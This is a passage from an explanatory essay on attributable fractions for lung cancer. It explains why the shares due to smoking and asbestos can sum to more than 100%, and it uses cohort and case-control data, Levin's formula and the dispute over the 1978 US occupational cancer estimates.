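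The sum exceeds the joint attributable fraction by (RSA − RA − RS + 1)/RSA, which is 72% for the insulators. Some papers report this number by itself. *Risk factors of renal dysfunction and their interaction*, a study of paint workers exposed to low levels of lead, calls it the proportion attributable to interaction.

*Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, a paper about shift work, warns that the sum may exceed 100% even when the exposures do not reinforce each other, which seems to contradict the result for additive effects. In its example, 20% of a population has an exposure that doubles the risk, 30% has one that triples it, and nobody has both. The paper calculates shares of 16.7% and 37.5%, a total of 54%, although the two exposures together account for only about 44% of cases.

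The mismatch arises because the paper calculates the 16.7% as if everyone without the first exposure had only the background risk, when 30% of the population has triple that risk because of the second exposure. The paper makes the same mistake with the second share. The average risk in this population is 1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 times the background risk. The first exposure contributes 0.2 of that, or 11%, and the second contributes 0.6, or 33%, which do add up to 44%.

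### The same condition by type of case

The condition is easier to understand if each person's outcome under each combination of exposures is fixed in advance. Two exposures give four combinations, each of which can end in disease or no disease, so there are 16 possible patterns. Greenland and Charles Poole analysed all 16 in 1988. If neither exposure ever prevents disease, only six patterns remain. People with one of these patterns never get the disease, and the other five patterns are the possible types of case among people with both exposures.

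| Type of case | With neither exposure | With asbestos only | With smoking only | With both | Counts in the share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would occur anyway | Disease | Disease | Disease | Disease | Neither |
| Due to smoking only | None | None | Disease | Disease | Smoking |
| Due to asbestos only | None | Disease | None | Disease | Asbestos |
| Either exposure is enough | None | Disease | Disease | Disease | Neither |
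| Needs both | None | None | None | Disease | Both |

In people of the fourth type, smoking and asbestos would each have caused lung cancer without the other. Their cases count in neither share, because removing one exposure leaves the other to cause the disease. Pearce and Greenland's cohort is assumed to have no such cases.

Let D be the number of cases that would occur anyway, S the number due to smoking only, A the number due to asbestos only, E the number for which either exposure is enough and B the number that need both. Removing smoking prevents S + B cases, and removing asbestos prevents A + B. The sum of the shares is therefore

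(S + A + 2B) / (D + S + A + E + B),

and it is greater than 1 when

B > D + E.

The shares add up to more than 100% when the cases that need both exposures outnumber the cases that would occur anyway plus those for which either exposure alone is enough. Cases due to only one exposure count once each, so they don't affect whether the sum is above or below 100%, but more of them would bring it closer to 100%.

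Lung cancer meets this condition by a wide margin because it is rare in people with neither exposure. In the insulators' figures, D is only about 19 of every 1,000 deaths. A disease that is common without the exposures would have a much larger D, so its shares would be less likely to add up to 100%.

The condition assumes that neither exposure ever prevents the disease, which is reasonable for smoking and asbestos. Even without that assumption, a sum above 100% shows that at least one person would get the disease with both exposures but with neither one alone. To see why, suppose each person has a score for each combination of exposures, 1 if they would get the disease and 0 if they would not. Subtracting the smoking-only and asbestos-only scores from the score with both exposures gives a positive result only for a person of this kind. If the risk with both exposures is higher than the two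 single-exposure risks added together, the average result is positive, so at least one such person must exist.

*Testing for Mechanistic Interactions in Long-Term Follow-Up Studies* uses the same threshold, written as RSA − RA − RS + 1 > 1, as a specific test for sufficient causes that contain both exposures. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (2012) extends such tests to any number of causes, whether or not we assume that exposures never prevent disease. If chance and bias don't explain it, a sum above 100% is evidence that some people got the disease only because they had both exposures.

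### What the death rates cannot reveal

The rates do not show how many people of each type there are. Pearce and Greenland show this with a cohort of two people. In the first version, one person gets the disease from either exposure and the other gets it only from both together. Smoking alone causes one case, asbestos alone causes one, and both together cause two. In the second version, one person gets the disease only from smoking and the other only from asbestos. The numbers of cases are the same, although nobody in the second version needs both exposures.

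The shares are also the same. In each version, removing smoking would prevent one of the two cases, and so would removing asbestos, so each share is 50% and the sum is 100%. In the first version, both shares count the same person's case and neither counts the other person's. In the second, each person's case is counted once. Someone who saw only the risks would find the effects perfectly additive and, in the first version, might wrongly conclude that no one had needed both exposures.

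The rates do give the difference between the two types, B − E. The figure of 718 insulators' deaths that "need both" is this difference, so if either exposure was enough for some deaths, the number that needed both is higher than 718 by the same amount. Of every 1,000 deaths, asbestos without smoking is enough to cause 78, not counting the background, and these 78 include every death for which either exposure is enough. So if the exposures never prevent lung cancer, E is between 0 and 78, and between 718 and 796 deaths needed both. The smoking and asbestos shares remain 90% and 80% throughout this range.

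The rates are an even poorer guide to biology, because many different mechanisms could produce the same pattern of risk. Pearce and Greenland note that two-stage cancer models can fit the observed rates as well as models with more stages. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* concludes that the sufficient-cause model is more useful for thinking about causes than for drawing inferences from data, since several mechanisms are often consistent with the same effect in the same person. That seems right for the shares of lung cancer, because the model shows why they overlap but cannot identify the unknown factors that act with smoking and asbestos, or the men who had them.

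The fractions can also understate how often an exposure played a part, as Greenland and Robins showed with their leukaemia cases. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain why with an example of 100 people who lack a certain gene and 100 who are otherwise identical. After 12 years the first group has five liver cancers and the second has three, so the fraction attributable to the missing gene is 2/5, or 40%. But the missing gene played a part in three of the five cancers, or 60%. The fraction misses one of those three because that person would have developed the disease within the 12 years anyway, through a different set of causes that included hepatitis C and alcohol. Poole (2010), in *How many are affected?*, accepts the basic point but warns against examples that ignore deaths from other causes. So for a rare disease followed over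 a fixed period, the percentages of cases in which smoking and asbestos each played a part could add up to more than the attributable fractions, but not to less.

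## What later studies of asbestos and smoking give

The insulators in the 1979 study had worked in heavy dust for decades, and only four or five of those who died of lung cancer had never smoked. Later studies have covered larger groups, lighter exposures and other countries. In most of their data the two shares still add up to more than 100%, but the total is usually far below the insulators' 170%. The smoking share is still high in almost all of the studies, but the asbestos share is about 20% to 35% in most of them, compared with 80% for the insulators.

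### The insulators again

Markowitz, Levin and colleagues (2013), in *Asbestos, asbestosis, smoking, and lung cancer*, studied the North American insulators again. They followed 2,377 men who had given a work and smoking history and had a chest X-ray and a breathing test between 1981 and 1983, using a national register of deaths to identify lung cancer deaths up to 2008. They compared these men with 54,243 male blue-collar workers without asbestos exposure, whose jobs and smoking habits another study had recorded in 1982. Lung cancer killed 339 of the insulators, 19% of those who died.

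The X-rays allowed the researchers to separate men with asbestosis from men without it, and the two groups gave very different results. Among insulators without asbestosis, the rate ratio was 3.6 for nonsmokers and 14.4 for smokers. Smokers in the comparison group had a ratio of 10.3. If the effects of smoking and asbestos simply added, the joint ratio would be 12.9, and if they multiplied it would be 37. The observed 14.4 is close to the additive figure, and the shares are

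smoking share = (14.4 − 3.6) / 14.4 = 75%

asbestos share = (14.4 − 10.3) / 14.4 = 28%,

which add up to 103%.

Among insulators with asbestosis, the ratio was 7.4 for nonsmokers and 36.8 for smokers. The smokers' ratio is more than twice the additive figure of 16.7 but only about half of 76, the product of the separate ratios. The smoking share is 80% and the asbestos share is 72%, which add up to 152%.

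The sum for men without asbestosis could easily have fallen below 100% by chance. The 95% interval for their joint ratio of 14.4 is 10.7 to 19.4, which gives sums from 70% to 128% if the other two ratios are held fixed. For men with asbestosis, the same calculation gives 141% to 161%. The data on men without asbestosis also do not quite exclude a multiplicative effect. The interval for the ratio of 3.6 goes down to 1.7, and 1.7 × 10.3 is 17.5, which is inside the interval for the joint ratio. But the ratio of 3.6 would have to be much too high and the joint ratio of 14.4 too low.

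### Pooled studies and lighter exposures

Much of the later evidence comes from case–control studies, which compare the past exposures of people who have lung cancer (the cases) with those of similar people who do not (the controls). This gives an odds ratio, which is close to the rate ratio when the disease is rare. The design is useful for studying lung cancer in never-smokers because researchers can collect these cases from many hospitals instead of waiting for a few to occur in one workforce.

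*Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues, 2015) combined ten case–control studies and, separately, seven cohort studies. About nine in ten people in the cohort studies came from the 2013 insulator study, so the pooled cohort result is not independent of that study.

Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues (2017) pooled the original records from 14 case–control studies in Europe and Canada, with 16,901 cases and 20,965 controls, in *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis*. They estimated each person's asbestos exposure from a list of past jobs, using workplace dust measurements. Of the male cases, 488 had never smoked, compared with a handful in the 1979 study.

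Two more sets of figures come from a British cohort of 93,966 male asbestos workers and a case–control study of men in Stockholm, which is also part of Olsson's pool. Both are among the 15 asbestos studies reviewed in *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* (El Zoghbi, Salameh and colleagues, 2017). The review does not list the smoking-only ratios, but they can be calculated because it gives the joint ratio as a multiple of the product of the asbestos-only and smoking-only ratios. For the British workers, the joint ratio is 26.2, the asbestos-only ratio is 1.6 and the multiple is 0.9, so the smoking-only ratio must be about 26.2 / (1.6 × 0.9), or 18.

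| Population | Design and size | RA | RS | RSA | Smoking share | Asbestos share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulators without asbestosis | Cohort: 2,377 insulators in all, 54,243 comparison workers | 3.6 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 75% | 28% | 103% |
| Insulators with asbestosis | Same cohort | 7.4 | 10.3 | 36.8 | 80% | 72% | 152% |
| Ten pooled case–control studies | 10,223 people | 1.70 | 5.65 | 8.70 | 80% | 35% | 116% |
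| Seven pooled cohorts | 64,924 people | 2.72 | 6.42 | 8.90 | 69% | 28% | 97% |
| Men in Europe and Canada | 14 pooled case–control studies: 13,587 male cases, 16,410 male controls | 1.26 | 9.23 | 11.9 | 89% | 22% | 112% |
| British asbestos workers | Cohort: 93,966 men | 1.6 | about 18 | 26.2 | 94% | 31% | about 124% |
| Stockholm men | Case–control: 1,038 cases, 2,359 controls | 4.2 | about 22 | 28.6 | 85% | 23% | about 108% |

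(Some sums differ by a point from the shares beside them because of rounding.)

Only the pooled cohorts give shares that add up to less than 100%. Their shares total 97%, but they still overlap, because removing both exposures would prevent only 89% of the cases.

The result for men in Europe and Canada is the hardest to attribute to chance. RSA − RA − RS + 1 is above 1 whenever the shares add up to more than 100%. It is 0.76 in the pooled cohorts and 1.5 for insulators without asbestosis. Olsson and colleagues estimated it directly as 2.44 for the men in Europe and Canada, with a 95% interval from 1.89 to 3.08, which is entirely above 1.

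The sum also depends on the type of lung cancer. In the same men it is about 120% for squamous-cell cancer and 111% for small-cell cancer, but 99% for adenocarcinoma, the most common type in people who have never smoked. For women, the ratios for all types together give a sum of 111%, although asbestos alone did not raise their risk. Few of the women had much exposure, so this figure is less certain.

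### Why the asbestos share varies so much

Asbestos accounts for 22% of lung cancers among exposed smokers in the European and Canadian group and 80% among American insulators who smoked, probably mainly because the insulators were exposed to more dust. Half of the exposed male controls in Europe and Canada had a lifetime total of about 1.2 fibre-years or less, where one fibre-year is a year of work in air containing one fibre per millilitre. Only 90 of nearly 30,000 men had reached 15 fibre-years. At the levels that Selikoff and his colleagues estimated for the insulators, a man would have passed 15 fibre-years within four years.

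For the same reason, the sum is a poor guide to whether the effects multiply. The ratios for men in Europe and Canada fit multiplication almost exactly (1.26 × 9.23 is 11.6, and the observed ratio is 11.9), yet the shares add up to only 112%. For insulators with asbestosis, the observed ratio is well below the product, but the shares add up to 152% because both single-exposure ratios are large.

Klebe and colleagues argue that asbestosis is primarily a marker for heavy exposure and that asbestos can cause lung cancer without it, while other researchers hold that asbestosis is a necessary step. In a Finnish study that Klebe and colleagues discuss, researchers counted the fibres in the lungs of 113 lung-cancer patients and of 297 people examined after death. The odds ratio for the highest fibre counts was 5.3, but it fell to 2.8 (interval 0.9 to 8.7) when the researchers excluded cases with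 any sign of asbestosis. This is only weak support for Klebe and colleagues' view. The 2013 study of insulators supports it better, since nonsmokers without asbestosis on their X-rays had 3.6 times the normal risk of lung cancer. However, the X-rays may have missed some early scarring, because 1.3% of this group later died of asbestosis.

If asbestosis is a marker for dose, the 103% applies to less heavily exposed men and the 152% to more heavily exposed men in the same trade. But smoking also affects who gets asbestosis. *Cigarette smoking decreases macrophage-dependent clearance to impact the biological effects*, a 2025 review, cites a US Navy screening programme in which 3.1% of smokers had definite abnormalities of the lung tissue on X-ray, compared with 1.1% of nonsmokers. So some of the insulators with asbestosis might not have developed it if they had never smoked. The 80% share for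 smoking is calculated as if they would have had it anyway, so it may be too low.

The effect of fibre type is harder to separate from other factors. In the three cohorts that Ngamwong and colleagues list as exposed to chrysotile, or white asbestos, the pooled ratios are 2.58, 3.58 and 5.04, and the shares add up to only 78%. But all three cohorts were miners, and mining may differ from other asbestos work. Henderson, Rödelsperger and colleagues (2004), in *After Helsinki*, point out that chrysotile miners and millers in Quebec had one of the lowest rates of asbestos-related lung cancer on record, while textile workers in South Carolina who used chrysotile from Quebec had one of the highest. The risks differed at least 30-fold. Researchers have suggested fibre length, mineral oils and traces of other types of asbestos as reasons, but Henderson and colleagues find none of these convincing.

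Several studies also used comparison groups that had some exposure. In the Quebec cohort that Ngamwong and colleagues used, men with up to 100 fibre-years counted as unexposed. The British study compared men who had worked with asbestos for at least 30 years with men who had done so for less than ten. One case–control study counted people who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day as nonsmokers. A share calculated from such groups is the proportion of deaths that would have been avoided if heavily exposed people had been lightly exposed. This is smaller than the share for removing the exposure altogether, so these definitions tend to lower the sum.

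Pooling adds another difficulty, because Ngamwong and colleagues averaged each of the three ratios separately, giving more weight to the studies that measured that ratio most precisely. A study with many smokers and few never-smokers can count for a lot in the joint ratio and little in the asbestos-only ratio, so the three averages together do not describe any actual workforce. The difference between 97% and 116% is therefore not very meaningful.

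Never-smokers are still scarce in most cohorts. In the British cohort, only 32 of the men who died of lung cancer had never smoked. In a Chinese factory study included in El Zoghbi's review, the asbestos-only ratio was 7.5, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 63. This scarcity makes the smoking share uncertain, but it cannot explain why the asbestos share is so much lower than in 1979.

### Do the effects add or multiply?

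Two reviews published in 2001 disagreed about whether the effects of asbestos and smoking multiply. Lee found no overall departure from multiplication. He estimated that the proportional increase in risk from asbestos was 0.90 times as large in smokers as in nonsmokers, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.20. A value of 1 would mean that the effects multiply. Liddell considered the multiplicative theory untenable because the factor by which asbestos raised risk seemed to be about twice as large in nonsmokers as in smokers, whatever the type of fibre.

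Liddell's later study of the Quebec miners and millers covered 7,279 men, of whom 533 died of lung cancer. It reports the synergy index, which is the excess risk from both exposures together divided by the sum of their separate excess risks:

S = (RSA − 1) / (RA + RS − 2).

The index is 1 if the effects add. For the Quebec men it was 1.1, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.41, which is consistent with addition. The effect of asbestos was 1.69 times as large in nonsmokers as in smokers. This ratio would be 1 if the effects multiplied, and its interval, from 0.87 to 3.28, is also consistent with that. The study's 533 deaths were not enough to rule out either pattern.

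Erren, Jacobsen and Piekarski (1999), in *Synergy between asbestos and smoking on lung cancer risks*, examined 12 studies and found in every one that the joint effect was greater than the sum of the separate effects. The average synergy index was 1.64 (interval 1.33 to 2.03), and they attributed a third of the lung cancers among exposed smokers to the interaction. An index of 1.64 means that the interaction makes up 39% of the excess risk. If it also makes up 33% of all cases, the excess must be about 85% of all cases. The smoking and asbestos shares both include the interaction, so they add up to roughly 85% + 33%, or 118%.

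El Zoghbi and colleagues conclude that there is no multiplicative interaction between smoking and asbestos. By this they mean that the joint ratio did not differ significantly from the product of the separate ratios. The data are therefore compatible with a multiplicative joint effect, though the phrase can be misread as evidence against one. Thirteen of the 14 studies that tested this found no significant difference. The exception was the Stockholm study, where the joint ratio was 0.31 times the product.

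Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists when a study is small, and some of these studies were very small for the purpose. For crocidolite (blue asbestos) miners in Australia, the interval for the relative effect of asbestos in nonsmokers and smokers was 0.12 to 20.5. El Zoghbi and colleagues also found too few tests of additivity to reach a conclusion, partly because the usual statistical models test for multiplication automatically. All five studies that did test additivity had estimates above the additive figure. El Zoghbi and colleagues classify one of the five, a Dutch study, as showing no additive interaction, although its interval for the excess over additivity, 0.13 to 4.89, is entirely above zero. They may have compared the interval with 1, which is the right reference value for the synergy index but not for this measure.

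Klebe and colleagues disagree with Liddell and argue that a multiplicative model fits best, citing the British cohort and Olsson's pooled analysis. Ngamwong and colleagues prefer a joint effect that is more than additive but less than multiplicative. The cohort studies in their analysis support this, since the joint ratio is 0.51 times the product of the separate ratios. But in the case–control studies the figure is 0.91, with an interval that includes 1, the value for a multiplicative effect. The evidence that the joint effect is more than additive is fairly strong, but the evidence that it is multiplicative is mixed, and the answer may differ between workforces.

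The shares can add up to more than 100% whether or not the two risks multiply. Suppose the relative risk for both exposures together is only half the product of the separate relative risks, as Liddell's review implies, and smoking alone multiplies the risk by 10. The shares still add up to more than 100% if asbestos alone multiplies the risk by more than 2.5.

Recent publications still differ on how smoking and asbestos combine to affect lung cancer risk. *Asbestos-Related Lung Cancer* (2020), a study from Indonesia of 336 patients and 360 controls, reported a joint effect greater than multiplicative. *The role of pathologists in the diagnosis of occupational lung diseases* (2024), by a European Society of Pathology working group, described the effect as multiplicative. *Mortality from Pleural and Lung Cancer in Railway Maintenance Workers* (Scarso, Novelli and colleagues, 2025) concluded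 that it was additive.

Scarso and colleagues followed 2,197 men who had maintained railway carriages in Bologna. Of the 109 who died of lung cancer, the researchers knew the smoking habits of only 22, including four never-smokers. All 22 were blue-collar workers, so the comparison group of white-collar workers had no lung-cancer deaths with a known smoking history. The researchers filled in the missing histories at random, using the proportion of smokers in each type of job. This understates the harm of smoking, because men who die of lung cancer are more likely to have smoked than others in the same type of job. The white-collar workers had also been exposed to asbestos, since 4.4% of their deaths were from pleural cancer, which is rare without it. The synergy index averaged 0.92, with an interval from −5.1 to 6.9, which is too wide to show whether smoking and asbestos act synergistically.

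Laboratory work shows several ways smoke and asbestos could reinforce each other. According to Klebe and colleagues, asbestos fibres increase the uptake of some of the main carcinogens in tobacco smoke by the cells that line the lungs, and smoke makes the fibres bind more strongly to these cells. Smoke also makes it harder for the lungs to clear fibres, so a smoker may retain more of them than a nonsmoker who has breathed the same air. Ngamwong and colleagues add that both agents cause chronic inflammation, that many chemicals in smoke damage DNA directly, and that the iron in some types of asbestos helps produce other damaging molecules. These mechanisms make it plausible that the joint effect exceeds the additive figure, but they do not show how large it would be, and animal experiments with both agents have given contradictory results. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research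 agency, notes that when the biology is too uncertain to settle which model to use, researchers often choose one out of convention or convenience.

### A shortcut that gives the wrong sum

For the 2013 insulators without asbestosis, the shares due to smoking and asbestos add up to 103%. Applying the formula (RR − 1)/RR to each single-exposure ratio gives an incorrect total of 162%, with 72% from the asbestos-only ratio of 3.6 and 90% from the smoking-only ratio of 10.3.

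Asbestos accounts for 72% of the lung-cancer deaths among insulators who did not smoke, and smoking accounts for 90% of those among smokers who never worked with asbestos, but neither figure applies to men who did both. The asbestos share for these men must be calculated by comparing them with smokers who never worked with asbestos, whose ratio was 10.3. Asbestos raised the smokers' risk by a factor of 14.4 / 10.3, or about 1.4, and putting the unrounded factor into the formula gives an asbestos share of 28%.

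The shortcut works only if the effects multiply. In that case RSA = RA × RS, so asbestos raises the risk by the same factor in smokers as in nonsmokers:

(RSA − RS) / RSA = 1 − RS / (RA × RS) = 1 − 1/RA = (RA − 1) / RA.

In the 1979 data, the effects of smoking and asbestos nearly multiplied and the shortcut gives 171% instead of 170%, so anyone who learns the method from that example won't notice a problem. For the cohorts pooled by Ngamwong and colleagues, it gives 148% instead of 97%.

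In *After Helsinki*, Henderson and colleagues correctly explain that attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%. Their example is a patient with a ratio of 8 for smoking and 4 for asbestos, and they use the shortcut to assign 87.5% to smoking and 75% to asbestos. If the effects multiply, as Henderson and colleagues assume elsewhere in the review, the joint ratio is 32 and both shares are right. If the effects only add, the joint ratio is 11 and the shares are 64% for smoking and 27% for asbestos, which add up to 91%.

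The mistake could change the outcome of a compensation claim. Where a court requires a ratio above 2, an insulator who smoked and had no asbestosis would pass with the nonsmokers' ratio of 3.6 but fail with the smokers' ratio of 1.4.

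## Whole populations, and the argument that no room is left for asbestos

The shares of 90% and 80% apply to men who both smoked and worked with asbestos. Health agencies usually ask how much of a whole country's cancer is due to tobacco or to work, and most people have never handled asbestos. Epidemiologists answer that question with the population attributable fraction, which is the attributable fraction calculated for exposed and unexposed people together.

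### Levin's formula

The population fraction depends on how many people have the exposure as well as on how harmful it is. Let p be the proportion of people who have it and RR the rate ratio, and count the death rate in unexposed people as 1. Exposed people then die at the rate RR, and the average for the whole population is

(1 − p) + p × RR = 1 + p(RR − 1).

Without the exposure the average would be 1, so the part that would disappear is p(RR − 1). As a share of the actual rate, that is

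population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

This is Levin's formula, which the American epidemiologist Morton Levin published in 1953. If half of a population smokes and the rate ratio for smoking is 10.85, as in the insulation workers' study, the fraction is 4.925/5.925, or 83%. If everyone smokes, p is 1 and the formula reduces to (RR − 1)/RR, which gives 91%. An exposure with a rate ratio of 5 accounts for 29% of cases if one person in ten is exposed, but only 4% if one in a hundred is.

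Some exposures cannot fall to zero, since everyone has a body weight and a diet. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025), part of the Global Burden of Disease project, therefore defines the fraction as the fall in cancer risk if exposure dropped to the level with the lowest risk. For smoking and asbestos, zero is a reasonable choice for that level.

### A made-up population

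In a hypothetical population of a million people, half smoke and a tenth have worked with asbestos. Smoking is as common among asbestos workers as among everyone else, so 50,000 people have both exposures. If each group dies of lung cancer at the rate found in the 1979 study, one year's deaths are as follows.

| Group | People | Deaths per 100,000 | Deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 450,000 | 11.3 | 51 |
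| Asbestos only | 50,000 | 58.4 | 29 |
| Smoking only | 450,000 | 122.6 | 552 |
| Both | 50,000 | 601.6 | 301 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 93.3 | 933 |

If nobody had smoked, 900,000 people would have died at the rate of 11.3 and 100,000 at the rate of 58.4. That makes 160 deaths instead of 933, so the smoking share is 83%. If nobody had worked with asbestos, half of the population would have died at the rate of 11.3 and half at the rate of 122.6. That makes about 670 deaths, so the asbestos share is 28%. The two shares add up to 111%. With neither exposure there would have been 113 deaths, so the joint attributable fraction is 88%.

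Levin's formula gives the same asbestos share, provided the rate ratio compares all asbestos workers with everyone else. The average rates in the two groups are 330 and 67 per 100,000, a ratio of 4.93, and with p at 10% the fraction is 28%. The formula works here because asbestos workers smoke no more than other people in this population. If they smoked more, the ratio would include some of the harm done by tobacco, and the formula would overstate the asbestos share.

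Now suppose that only 2% of the population has worked with asbestos, and leave everything else as it was.

| | 10% worked with asbestos | 2% worked with asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 933 | 722 |
| Smoking share | 83% | 83% |
| Asbestos share | 28% | 7% |
| Sum of the shares | 111% | 90% |
| Joint attributable fraction | 88% | 84% |
| Deaths counted under both causes | 216 | 43 |

In the second population, the 83% of deaths due to smoking and the 7% due to asbestos overlap, so other causes account for more than the remaining 10%. Removing asbestos would prevent 53 deaths, and removing smoking would prevent 43 of the same 53. That is 82% of the asbestos deaths, the same proportion as in the first population. Asbestos and smoking interact just as strongly in both populations, and the sum fell below 100% in the second only because fewer people had both exposures.

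With these death rates, the sum passes 100% when the deaths counted under both causes outnumber the 113 that would have happened without either exposure. This happens when more than about 26,000 people, or 2.6% of the population, have both exposures. The sum is therefore above 100% in the first population, where 5% have both, but not in the second, where 1% do. Sums for whole countries can easily stay below 100%, even when a large share of the deaths among people with both exposures is counted under both causes.

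### One cause per cancer

In the late 1970s the US government was deciding how strictly to control carcinogens at work, and most published estimates suggested that work caused little cancer. Bridbord, Decoufle and colleagues collected these figures in *Estimates of the Fraction of Cancer in the United States* (1978). Higginson and Muir had put the occupational share at 1% to 3% in 1976. In 1977, Ernst Wynder and Gio Gori gave about 4% for men and 2% for women, and Philip Cole gave upper limits of 15% for men and 5% for women.

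Wynder and Gori divided cancers among diet, tobacco, radiation, occupation, alcohol and hormones, and put each cancer under a single heading. The results are classification shares, meaning the percentage of cases filed under one heading when each case may be filed only once. These shares cannot total more than 100%, because a lung cancer filed under tobacco cannot also be filed under occupation, even if the patient was an insulator.

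Cole based his figure for men on splitting cancer deaths into two roughly equal groups. The first contained the cancers that cause the most deaths (lung, breast and colon) and some others, such as cervix and ovary. He judged that work had little to do with any of them. For the second group he used bladder cancer as a guide, because it was a known occupational cancer, yet only about 25% of cases were attributable to work. Half of 25% is 12.5%, which he raised to 15%. He put lung cancer in the first group on the grounds that it is "90% cigarette-smoking-induced".

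That reason assumes that deaths due to smoking cannot also be due to work. In the made-up population where 10% of people have worked with asbestos, smoking accounts for 83% of lung-cancer deaths. Subtracting this from 100% would leave at most 17% for asbestos, but the correct asbestos share is 28%. In the population where 2% have worked with asbestos, the subtraction gives the same 17% limit, but the error is harder to notice because the correct share, 7%, is below that limit.

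Counting each death only once can distort the shares even more. If every death that would not have happened without smoking is counted under smoking, only 47 of the 933 deaths in the first population are left for asbestos. This is equivalent to removing smoking first. The share due to asbestos drops from 28% to 5% in the first population and from 7% to 1% in the second.

Scientists at three federal research agencies, for cancer, environmental health and workplace safety, wrote the 1978 paper. Bridbord and colleagues called Wynder and Gori's reasoning a fallacy of "one effect - one cause" explanations, and said Cole had made the same assumption. They gave the example of a person who drinks and smokes and gets mouth cancer. Alcohol alone appeared to be a minor cause of cancer, but people who both drank and smoked had 15 times the risk of people who did neither, so there was no sensible way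 to blame only one of the two. Citing the 1968 study of insulation workers, they wrote that most lung cancers attributable to asbestos are probably attributable to smoking as well. They concluded that if anyone could work out the correct percentages for all of Wynder and Gori's categories, the sum would be "considerably higher than 100".

People can make the same mistake when interpreting trends. Some argued that work could not be a major cause of cancer because total cancer rates, excluding smoking-related cancers, were flat or falling. Bridbord and colleagues called this sophistry, since the excluded cancers include lung and bladder cancer, for which occupational causes are among the best established. They also warned that anyone who thinks smoking fully explains the rise in lung cancer will probably not look for other causes. The made-up population supports their point. If 10% of people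 had always worked with asbestos and half the population then took up smoking, annual deaths would eventually rise from 160 to 933. Smoking would explain the whole rise, but asbestos would still account for 28% of the 933 deaths.

Rothman and Greenland returned to the dispute in 2005. They reported the government scientists' figure for occupation as up to 40%, and recalled that many scientists had thought it too high. Critics commonly added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and concluded that much less than 40% was left for occupation. Rothman and Greenland called this argument fallacious for the reason given in 1978, but they did not defend the 40% itself.

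The 1978 paper went further than its argument allowed when it said that a large fraction of the cancers that seem attributable to smoking are likely to be attributable to asbestos, radiation or other occupational exposures too. This is possible because causes can overlap, but the size of the fraction depends on how many smokers also had the other exposure and how heavy it was, both of which have to be measured. In the made-up populations, 28% of the deaths due to smoking were also due to asbestos when a tenth of people had worked with it, but only 7% were when a fiftieth had.

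### How the agencies reached 58,000 deaths a year

Bridbord and colleagues tried to count the workers exposed to asbestos. They projected that asbestos would cause 58,000 to 75,000 cancer deaths a year in the United States over the next three decades or so, or 13% to 18% of all cancer deaths.

They began with an estimate that 8 to 11 million people had worked with asbestos since the start of the Second World War, including 4.5 million in shipyards during the 1940s. About 4 million were thought to have had heavy exposure. Studies by Selikoff and others had found that, among heavily exposed workers who had died, 20% to 25% died of lung cancer, 7% to 10% of mesothelioma (cancer of the membranes around the lungs or abdomen) and 8% to 9% of cancers of the digestive system. They then multiplied the estimated numbers of exposed workers by percentages like these to project the number of deaths.

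| Step | Heavily exposed | Less heavily exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 4 million | 4 to 7 million |
| Risk of dying of these cancers | about 40% | a quarter of that, about 10% |
| Deaths | 1.6 million | 0.4 to 0.7 million |

The total is 2.0 to 2.3 million deaths. Spread over 30 to 35 years, that is roughly 58,000 to 75,000 a year.

This calculation wrongly attributes some background cancer deaths to asbestos. Bridbord and colleagues noted that about 0.35 million of the heavily exposed workers would have died of these cancers without any asbestos, but they left those deaths in the total. They also described the less exposed group as having a quarter of the *excess* risk, although the figure of 0.4 to 0.7 million deaths matches a quarter of the total risk. Removing the background deaths from both groups leaves about 1.6 to 1.8 million deaths, or 45,000 to 60,000 a year. The published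 range was therefore more than a quarter too high, even if every assumption about exposure was right.

The exposure assumptions were a bigger problem. The projection gave 4 million people a risk close to that of the insulators. But the insulators had typically spent decades in the trade, while many wartime shipyard workers had left within a few years. Among the more lightly exposed men in the pooled study from Europe and Canada, asbestos raised a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by only 26%, compared with more than 400% for the insulators. The projection partly allowed for dose by giving the less exposed half of the workforce a quarter of the insulators' risk, but this allowance was probably far too small.

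The paper also contains a much lower figure for asbestos, 13,900 cancers a year, based on the 1.6 million people then working with it. The general rate of lung cancer in men over 20 was 116 per 100,000 and the insulators' rate ratio was 6.6, so the expected excess was 5.6 × 116 per 100,000 × 1.6 million, or about 10,400 lung cancers. Adding a third for mesothelioma gives 13,900. Bridbord and colleagues considered this too low by a factor of four or five, because it left out everyone who had changed jobs or retired. Former workers do remain at risk, but people who pass quickly through a job also have short exposures, so multiplying the count by four or five without reducing the risk per person exaggerates the result.

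### The criticism

The fiercest attack came from Richard Doll, who had published the 1955 follow-up of asbestos workers, and Richard Peto, an Oxford statistician. *Politicians Make Bad Scientists*, Havender's 1981 essay in a magazine published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes them at length. They objected that the paper took risks from small groups of workers very heavily exposed for many years and applied them to everyone with any exposure. "This disregard of both dose and duration of exposure is indefensible", they wrote, and they said the resulting estimates were more than ten times too large. They compared this to supposing that a nonsmoker whose workmates smoke has a 20% risk of lung cancer because 20% of heavy smokers get it.

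This criticism is slightly unfair to the asbestos projection, which did separate heavy from lighter exposure, but it describes the rest of the paper well. For chromium, Bridbord and colleagues took a rate ratio of 5 from a study of 1,200 chromate workers and applied it to about 1.5 million people who might have been exposed to chromium at work, which gave 7,900 cancers a year. They did much the same for arsenic, benzene, nickel and petroleum products. They warned that the projections were crude, but still used them to suggest that other substances would cause at least 10% to 20% of cancer deaths, on top of the 13% to 18% from asbestos.

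The two upper figures add up to 38%, the number Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, publicized in a speech to trade unionists in September 1978. Adding them assumes that no cancer is counted in both figures. But most of the projected cancers were in the lung or elsewhere in the airways, and a man who had worked with both asbestos and chromium could be counted twice. The scientists had explained that the shares for smoking and asbestos overlap, but they treated the shares for different workplace carcinogens as if they did not.

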